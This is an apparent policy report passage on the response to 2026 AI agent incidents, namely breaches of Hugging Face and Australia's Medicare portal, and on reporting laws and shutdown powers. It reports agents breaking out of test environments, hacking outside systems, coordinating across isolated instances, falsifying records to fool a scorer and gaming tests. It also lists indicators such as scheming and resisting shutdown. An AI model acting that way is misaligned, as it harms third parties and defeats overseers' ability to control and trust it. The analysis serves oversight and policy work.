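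Organisations, legal powers and laboratories transferred best, because people could redirect them once they knew what threat they faced, while drugs transferred worst. But even a general capacity is useful only if it is large enough, and eight specialist beds could not be expanded to eight thousand. The least transferable part of Britain's preparation may have been the assumption that nobody could stop a pandemic, which discouraged officials from building the capacity they would have needed to try to stop one.

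This list is biased by hindsight, since it reflects what Covid-19 turned out to require, and a different disease would produce a different list. South Korea and Taiwan had prepared for coronaviruses and then faced another one, so their success is weaker evidence that preparation helps against an entirely new kind of threat. If the next pandemic spreads through water or insects, contact tracing might matter much less.

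Measuring how long governments take to act would provide better evidence than examining what their plans contain. Public health researchers have proposed a target called 7-1-7, which gives a country seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to begin an effective response. In a trial in five countries, 11 of 41 outbreaks met all three parts. If officials everywhere recorded these times for outbreaks of many diseases, researchers could see whether a country that became faster against one disease also became faster against unrelated ones. They would need to account for wealth, trust and geography, and to choose their measures before the next pandemic so that nobody could later pick the ones that fit the results.

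## Whether AI harms give warning in time

Researchers can time the response to an AI incident much as they time the response to an outbreak, and they can study several incidents from 2026 this way. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that another OpenAI agent had entered a government health portal in June. As far as investigators know, neither incident did much lasting damage, so they are a fair test of the claim that smaller accidents will come first and people will learn from them what to do.

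### Two expectations

The claim holds only if small incidents happen before a large one and people notice them, understand them and act in time. Sceptics can accept that small incidents will come first and still doubt that people will respond in time.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that loss of control will most likely emerge gradually, and that early detection would then allow people to intervene before serious harm occurs. According to Mengesha, many researchers expect that strict and costly rules will become politically possible only after harmful incidents or near misses. People can make this political prediction and still dread such an incident.

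Mengesha doubts that AI governance can develop through decades of practice and correction, as nuclear safety and disease control did. Because the possible harm is growing and the time to respond is shrinking, learning by doing may be "undesirable or infeasible". A warning that reaches someone senior may still come too late if the developer replaces the model before experts agree on what the warning means. Politicians may also fail to recognise the warning. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, which suggested that policymakers know little about what a loss of control could involve.

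### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the choice facing governments as an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Unlike Collingridge's dilemma, this one would exist even if AI stayed easy to change, because the evidence goes out of date. Uuk and colleagues' assessment of loss of control covered systems available up to mid-2025. In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that there was no hard evidence yet of AI's potential for loss of control. Five months later, hundreds of AI agents attacked an outside company over several days without being told to.

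Tests before release should provide evidence sooner. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often detect when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until people are using the model. The incidents of 2026 happened during the developers' own tests, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late.

The dilemma is less severe for measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, and Sunstein's argument also supports such measures. A duty to report incidents is cheap and easy to reverse, and it produces the evidence that legislators lack. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but the dilemma they describe seems to be a reason to start with such measures.

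### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's technical report on the attack describes about two months of warnings before it. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet when it was not allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of part of the research environment. They took that part offline and tightened the controls, and the security evaluations resumed on 7 July.

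Agents reached the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into part of Hugging Face's live infrastructure, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and some internal data. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and stopped it, though the exact dates are unclear. The disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, says "earlier this week", but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face would have detected it on about 11 July.

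Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who the attacker was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert showed OpenAI that agents were compromising its own infrastructure. The next day, the two companies compared findings and realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

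Hugging Face could shut out the intruder without knowing who it was, but only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source. OpenAI kept running the evaluation that had produced the attack until it connected the two. The delay in identifying the source therefore left other companies exposed for about a week after Hugging Face was safe.

Working out why the agents had done it took longer. OpenAI first said that they wanted the answers to the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, concluded instead that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had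 exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records examined. The agents were trying to mislead an automated scorer, not people. However, human investigators depend on the same records, so agents trying to deceive people could make a future incident much harder to reconstruct.

The investigation was independent but limited. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. The incidents in May were outside their remit, so OpenAI is the main source on the warnings it missed. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

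Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the attack a "warning shot" and reported that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. METR wants independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

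### The Australian health portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament, which provide the fullest chronology of the Australian incident. Between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice.

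OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI began this review because of the attack on Hugging Face. That attack was much more visible, and without it the Australian incident might have stayed hidden for longer or permanently.

On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived, and Australians heard about it on 24 September. OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

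Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports the widely quoted 84-day delay between the intrusion and the email. The figure appears to combine the American date of the intrusion, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email. The delay was 83 days if Australian dates are used for both.

The agent had seen aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". The response did not limit the impact, since nobody in the Australian government would have known to stop the agent if it had continued to alter or copy files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said investigators would also examine why government systems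 had missed the breach.

### Where the time went

Anthropic also disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One of the models had published software that ran on 15 systems.

| Incident | Start | Discovery | Attribution | Public disclosure |
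|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July, three days after agents reached the internet | About 11–13 July by Hugging Face; 19 July by OpenAI | 20 July | 16 July, attacker unknown; 21 July, OpenAI's role |
| Medicare portal (Australian dates) | 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | By 12 August; government told on 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | By 30 July | 30 July |

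In the Medicare case, OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for the first 54 of the 83 days before the email, and it spent the other 29 investigating and deciding what to do. OpenAI found the incident in its own records, so it discovered the intrusion and identified the source at the same time. At Hugging Face, the victim discovered the attack quickly but could not identify the source.

Both responses would have failed the time test for a harm that became irreversible within a day. Hugging Face might have acted in time if the harm had taken three days to become irreversible, but the Australian government would have been too late even if it had taken two months.

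The table probably makes detection look faster than it is, because it contains only incidents that are already known and so leaves out those that take the longest to find. If an agent broke into a system in October 2026 and the intrusion takes six months to discover, it cannot be added until April 2027.

### Whether reporting deadlines would have helped

Several laws now tell developers how soon they must report serious incidents. Their deadlines vary widely, and so does the harm that counts.

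| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Applies since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay" |
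| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

The EU's Omnibus law of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include systems that screen job applicants and those built into medical devices. These duties now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The law did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, so developers of the most capable ones must already report serious incidents. Following the code of practice is one way for them to show that they comply.

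None of these deadlines would have sped up the response to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI announced its role the day after making the connection. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour limit starting on 12 August would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the email. A five-day limit would have required one 24 days before the email, and a 15-day limit 14 days before. But the deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or its model's part in it, and by then 54 days had already passed.

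The Medicare intrusion probably would not have counted anyway. California's law covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape its controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue that the Hugging Face attack qualified, since the agents falsified records, but this would be much harder to argue for an agent that read some health statistics. The EU's definition also requires serious harm, and it is unclear how the Act applies to a research model that the developer never put on the market, such as the one mainly responsible for the July attack.

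Even a prompt report may not reach the victim, because these laws require developers to inform only a public authority. An email to California's emergency services office would not in itself have warned Services Australia. For disease outbreaks, a treaty at least sets out whom each government should tell.

Shorter deadlines also have drawbacks. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards agency, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. It also warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond. The Australian emails support the second point, since OpenAI's message sat for a day and a half in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

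A two-stage report could deal with the first problem. The developer would send the victim a short warning within a day or two, even if it was unsure of the facts, and a full analysis weeks later. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's reporting framework, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track". The good reasons for not publishing a security flaw until someone has fixed it do not apply to a private warning to the organisation that has the flaw.

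### What an early-warning scheme would watch

Reporting rules deal with incidents that someone has already discovered. Intelligence agencies use a method called "indications and warning" to spot threats earlier, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues adapt it to loss of control over AI. Analysts first list indicators, meaning behaviour that would suggest a threat is developing. They then look for indications, which are documented cases of that behaviour. An intelligence analyst might list troop movements near a border as an indicator of invasion, and a satellite photograph of tanks there would be an indication.

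The seven proposed indicators for AI are:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend
- manipulating people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing the wrong goal competently, after appearing to learn the right one in training
- drifting away from safe behaviour over time

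Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that researchers or users have already observed all seven indicators, so tracking how often they occur, where, and in what combination is more useful than listing which ones exist. Their report therefore adds a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. Levels 2 and 3 cover isolated and then repeated incidents in real use. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have fundamentally failed and people have few ways to contain the damage.

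The July attack is hard to place on this scale. It came from a controlled test, which suggests level 1. But the agents acquired access without permission, coordinated to get round human control, falsified records and harmed a real company, which matches much of level 4. The scale doesn't account for behaviour in a test that causes harm outside it, as happened in July. Officials who used the scale as a trigger would have to decide beforehand how to classify such cases, or they could spend the first days of an emergency arguing about the level.

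### False alarms and missed ones

A more sensitive monitoring system catches more dangerous behaviour but also raises more false alarms. In an invented example, a developer monitors a million agent runs, ten of which are dangerous. The system detects nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless runs. Staff receive about 1,009 alarms, of which fewer than 1 per cent are real.

It may still be worth investigating every alarm. If each investigation costs $50,000 and each dangerous run would do $20 million of damage, the developer spends about $50 million to avoid $180 million of damage. If only one run in the million were dangerous, the developer would spend about the same to avoid an expected $18 million. How sensitive the alarm should be therefore depends on how common dangerous runs are, and developers can only learn that by investigating many alarms.

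The calculation leaves out how people react to alarms. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a warning system's credibility and create pressure to relax its standards, while missed alarms let harm build up unseen. An engineer who has dismissed several hundred alarms in a week is likely to dismiss the next one.

On 27 June, OpenAI's tool detected unusual activity and raised an alert. Staff correctly traced the activity to the evaluation and decided that the evaluation could continue. A more sensitive tool would not have changed this decision. A rule agreed in advance might have, such as one that stops any test whose agents interfere with systems outside it and requires a named senior person to approve a restart. Such a rule would stop some harmless tests, but stopping a test for a day is far less disruptive than a government order to shut down a model that millions of people use. Developers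 can therefore tolerate many more false alarms than governments can.

### What had changed by December 2026

Companies reacted first. Five days after linking the July attack to the main model involved, OpenAI stopped training and running that model. In August it said it had also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic halted external security tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

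These measures did not prevent another incident. On 20 September an OpenAI agent bypassed internet restrictions during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI then paused much more of the work on its most capable models. Later that month it shelved a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI acted on a warning before releasing the model, as people who trust in early warnings hope companies will, but it alone decides when each pause ends.

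The American government mostly relied on promises. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Auditors with access to the right records might notice something like the June alert sooner than a company's managers did, but the company would still have to listen to them.

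Two American investigations also became public in September. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into the Hugging Face breach, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the FTC inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The main reporting laws in California, New York and the EU also predate the summer's incidents.

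Australia went further on 10 November, when its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that officials will also consider a new criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Companies that report incidents promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, which would give them a reason to report.

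Most of this was still a plan in December. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review recommends that officials consider reporting deadlines but sets no rule or start date. The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. It was working on AI standards before it announced the breach, which fits Kingdon's view that a crisis helps most when a proposal is already under way.

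The incidents give real but limited support to learning from near misses. The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to search its records and uncover the Medicare intrusion, which strengthened the case for a new law in Australia. But warnings inside OpenAI in May, June and early July had led only to local repairs. OpenAI made much larger changes after an outside company had been harmed and told the public. If people learn mainly from incidents that a victim notices and publicises, they will learn least about the hidden harms that worry Nam.

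Australia's response also shows how slowly governments learn even when they take an incident seriously. Any new law will come at least six months after the intrusion, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. The delay did little damage because the first incident was minor, but a government could not count on that if the next one were severe.

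## Who may act in an AI emergency, and what limits them

For more than a week in July 2026, only OpenAI could have stopped its agents at their source, and OpenAI did not know that they were attacking anyone. An American official who discovered the attacks first would have had no specific legal power to make the company stop the agents. Advocates of preparation want officials to be able to demand information from a developer, restrict access to a model and, as a last resort, order a shutdown. In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, says the federal government must have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models".

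Critics fear that emergency powers over AI will be vague, or that officials will overuse them or never give them up. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers have not made clear who would decide, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified. Some critics accept that a real AI emergency could require exceptional measures, so much of the argument is about how to word the laws that grant these powers.

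### Powers that already exist

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about EU-wide harm, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. Where necessary, it can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that refuse. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

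Legislators designed these powers for products on the market. A recall withdraws a model from customers, but it does not shut down copies running on computers that someone has rented with a stolen password.

Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* summarises a September 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The Centre found that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relies heavily on companies' voluntary commitments. It wanted the government's promised AI bill to let ministers obtain information, direct companies and restrict access to models during a crisis. A year later, the government had not introduced such a bill.

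UK ministers might use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to people, the environment or national security. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. No government has used this power, even during Covid-19, so nobody knows how well it would work against an AI company. The power also applies only within the United Kingdom, and most leading developers are American.

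In the United States, officials would have to look for an older law they could stretch to cover an AI emergency. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities during a war or a threat of war, but it is doubtful whether this covers a data centre running a rogue model. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to order developers to report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In its AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), his administration asks agencies to include AI in their existing incident response plans. Such plans can list whom officials should call, but they give officials no new authority over companies.

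Besides incident reports, California can require large developers to send the state's emergency services office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally, according to the text of its law on the legal database Counsel Stack. The office has no specific power to shut a model down.

### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The agencies call these systems "super intelligence" (SI) agents. A summary by lawyers in the National Law Review gives two new definitions. In an "SI control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security. A "near-miss"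 is an event that did not lead to such an incident but was about to, or foreseeably could have.

If a criminal hijacks an agent with hidden instructions, the agent's actions count as instructed, and the event is not a control incident. This distinction is sensible for studying why agents misbehave but less useful in the first hours of a response. In July, for example, Hugging Face could not tell whether it was dealing with a person or a runaway system. A law that used this definition would have to treat an unexplained case as a control incident until someone showed otherwise.

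The practices cover five stages:

- **Prepare:** limit what an agent can reach, rehearse, and start only when the organisation's leaders accept the risk
- **Detect:** watch for unexpected behaviour and protect the monitoring from the agent
- **Respond:** save the evidence, stop the agent and pause similar ones
- **Recover:** restart only after checking that the repaired controls work and would have caught the incident
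- **Report:** tell the organisations affected and the government, and tell the public where required

The recovery stage addresses one of OpenAI's mistakes. If the company had replayed the 5 July incident against its new controls, it might have found their weakness before resuming its security tests. Under the reporting stage, OpenAI would also have warned Services Australia.

These practices are voluntary. The lawyers still expect them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which would give them some force in the negligence cases that Shavell analysed. But a court applies such a benchmark only after the harm has occurred, and the practices give officials no way to overrule a company that decides to continue.

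### A rehearsal at RAND

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a two-hour game, "Robot Insurgency", in which players tried to manage a severe AI crisis. The game ran four times from spring 2025, with 11 to 14 people in each group. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and advised an imaginary president.

In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls and that have spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

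The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, including around Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could not easily do both, so they looked for steps that would be useful in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. Under the time test, these steps need not wait for attribution.

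The players also wanted to shut systems down but did not know which ones. They had no list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, no way to switch off particular machines without switching off many others, and little idea of how a shutdown would affect the public. They would have needed help from the companies that owned the machines, some of them abroad. In one run, players pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephone and computer networks needed to contact those companies. A legal power to order a shutdown would not have solved these problems.

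The exercise is weak evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. The designers chose a scenario in which agents spread worldwide within a week, so the results cannot show how likely that is. Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and one group of 12 had just one. RAND's analysts picked out the main themes from notes. Every player represented the government, so the exercise could not test whether a company would obey an order, or how fast. The players also asked for capabilities without having to show that they would have worked. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future groups some of these capabilities to see what difference they make.

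### Proposals for a shutdown power

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the most detailed federal proposal in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to suspend or shut down a system after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop their systems at any time.

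The Secretary could act once a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. Other kinds require no harm, such as a system hiding something from its monitors or pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, the last would include a shopping agent that keeps ordering things its user does not want. The Secretary's order would have to be proportionate, which should prevent the closure of a major model over such a minor fault, but the trigger is still very broad, so Klaassen and Frazier's complaint about vagueness seems fair here.

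The bill might also not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that companies offer to others. The July attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the break-in took place outside the test, but OpenAI was still not offering the model to others.

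A company that defied an order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That is severe for a company that earns about $1.4 million a day from its model ($500 million a year), but a developer earning $100 million a day ($36.5 billion a year) might find it cheaper to pay than to comply. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably matter more to such a developer than the penalty.

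In late November the bill was still in committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* describes two other proposals before Congress: the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write standards for controlling agents, and an AI Emergency Button Act that a New Jersey Republican introduced in September. The Senate had already blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill with the same name.

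California went further in November. The recommendations that resulted from the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) include a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). In the order, issued two months earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom cited agents that defeated companies' security measures and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI.

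California officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control to order an AI model shut down. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order when the imminent danger passed, and then investigate. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the power is meant for cases when a company refuses to contain its own system.

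The state would also make developers prepare to carry out such an order. According to Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, developers would have to work out shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent testers would check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The recommendations include the caveat that a model already running on somebody else's servers is hard to disable.

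None of this is law, and state legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December. Congress might also limit what states can do. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with a higher threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. The government could block a model's release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. An outside evaluator would report the danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide.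 No other agency could stop a release, which might rule out California's proposed power. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high threshold and a single regulator, though requiring a judge's decision first would also protect smaller developers from an overzealous official.

Some security specialists doubt any of these orders would work cleanly. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and many kinds of network, and that officials would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, warned that businesses that rely on a model could have their work disrupted overnight. His objection is much weaker against an order to stop an unreleased model with no customers than against an order to switch off a widely used model for everyone.

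### Limits learned from Covid-19

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in October 2026 that states should limit emergency powers over AI before anyone is tempted to abuse them. Many state laws define an emergency broadly enough to include any man-made threat to life or property. Once a governor declares an emergency, these laws may let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. A state with no AI emergency law may therefore still have emergency powers that cover AI, defined much less precisely than they would be in a law written for AI.

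Michigan and Pennsylvania changed the limits on their governors' emergency powers during the Covid-19 pandemic. In October 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely. Pennsylvania's governor could declare an emergency for 90 days and renew it without the legislature's consent until May 2021, when voters amended the state constitution to end a declaration after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Cato describes these reforms as reactive and needlessly partisan because they came after governors had used the powers.

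Cato wants a governor to have objective findings before declaring an AI emergency, possibly from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. An approved declaration would still expire after a fixed time, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. Legislators would list the powers available and leave out the most sweeping ones, such as taking over property.

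Cato says that none of this would stop a governor from responding in the first hours. But the demand for independent findings could, because the developer's own warning may be the only evidence on the first day of a hidden incident. A law could avoid this problem by allowing a very short order based on that warning and requiring independent evidence to renew the order.

Limiting one emergency power may lead officials to use another. Within days of the Michigan ruling, the state's health department issued similar mask requirements and limits on gatherings under a different law, from 1978. Legislators could prevent this by making an AI emergency law the only source of authority over AI systems, but officials would then have no power to use against a danger the law had failed to describe.

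| Design | Trigger | Who decides | What the order can do | Duration and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Serious concern about an EU-wide risk, or other need for action | European Commission | Require safeguards; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No set duration; EU courts can review |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Suspend access or shut a system down | No end date; the company can petition the Secretary and then a federal court |
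| California (recommendations) | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | State officials | The least restrictive measure that works | Until the imminent danger passes; a court can suspend the order |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage | Federal judge | Block a release | The judge reviews the evidence before any order |
| Cato's proposals | Independent findings | Governor, then legislature | Only the powers listed for AI | Lapses unless the legislature approves it, for example within 14 days |

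The biggest weakness of the AI Kill Switch Act is that its orders have no end date. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, the Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the order would stay in force unless somebody acted to end it. An expiry date would make officials justify keeping an order in place. This matters because an official who lifts an order too soon may be blamed for a disaster, while one who leaves it in place too long will probably be criticised only by the company and its customers.

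In a hypothetical case, a shutdown costs the public $100 million a day and removes a 1 per cent chance of $50 billion of harm. Removing that chance is worth $500 million, so the shutdown is worthwhile if it lasts less than five days. If investigators find on the third day that the chance is only 0.1 per cent, removing it is worth $50 million, which is less than the cost of one more day. This is a good reason to demand new evidence for each renewal, as Cato proposes.

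The purpose of an order determines whether a judge should decide before or after it is issued. A developer can usually wait a week to release a model, and the delay lets a judge hear both sides. If a model is already spreading, an official has to act first, and a judge reviews the order a few days later. Anthropic's procedure suits a release much better than an escape, because the evaluator's report alone could take three days.

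### When an incident crosses a border

An order from California or Washington may not reach computers abroad. Players in all four runs of the RAND exercise thought they would need help from other governments, including China's, and wanted a back channel to Beijing set up beforehand. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. For it to work in an emergency, both governments will need to know which events to report and who will answer.

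Nuclear accidents provide a precedent for a duty to warn other countries. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation before the Soviet government had announced the accident. Five months later, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to warn others promptly if an accident may spread significant radiation across its borders. This test is simpler to apply than the one in the health regulations, because a government can measure radiation and forecast the wind.

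A comparable rule for AI could require a warning in any of three cases: if an agent may have reached computers in another country or be about to, if containing it may require something only the other government can order, such as disconnecting a data centre, or if the incident may look like a deliberate attack by the state where it began. The RAND exercise suggests that the last case could be the most dangerous, because players who suspected that China was responsible wanted to prepare for war. An early message from Beijing that a Chinese company had lost control of an agent might have changed their advice, if they had believed it.

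Governments will be reluctant to send such messages to a rival because a warning can reveal a security flaw or the abilities of an unreleased model, and the rival may suspect a trick. Governments could reduce these risks by agreeing on a short message that gives the time of the incident, the computers affected, what the agent is doing and whom to call. Technical details could follow later or go only to allies.

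### The first 72 hours

To see what a prepared system might change, suppose that an unreleased model copies itself onto computers rented from two American cloud companies, as in the earlier example of rating a switch-off order. Its developer notices after 30 hours, and the model will reach computers abroad after 72. At the second company, the model is using a password stolen from a firm that manages hospital bookings, so suspending the firm's account would also interrupt the bookings.

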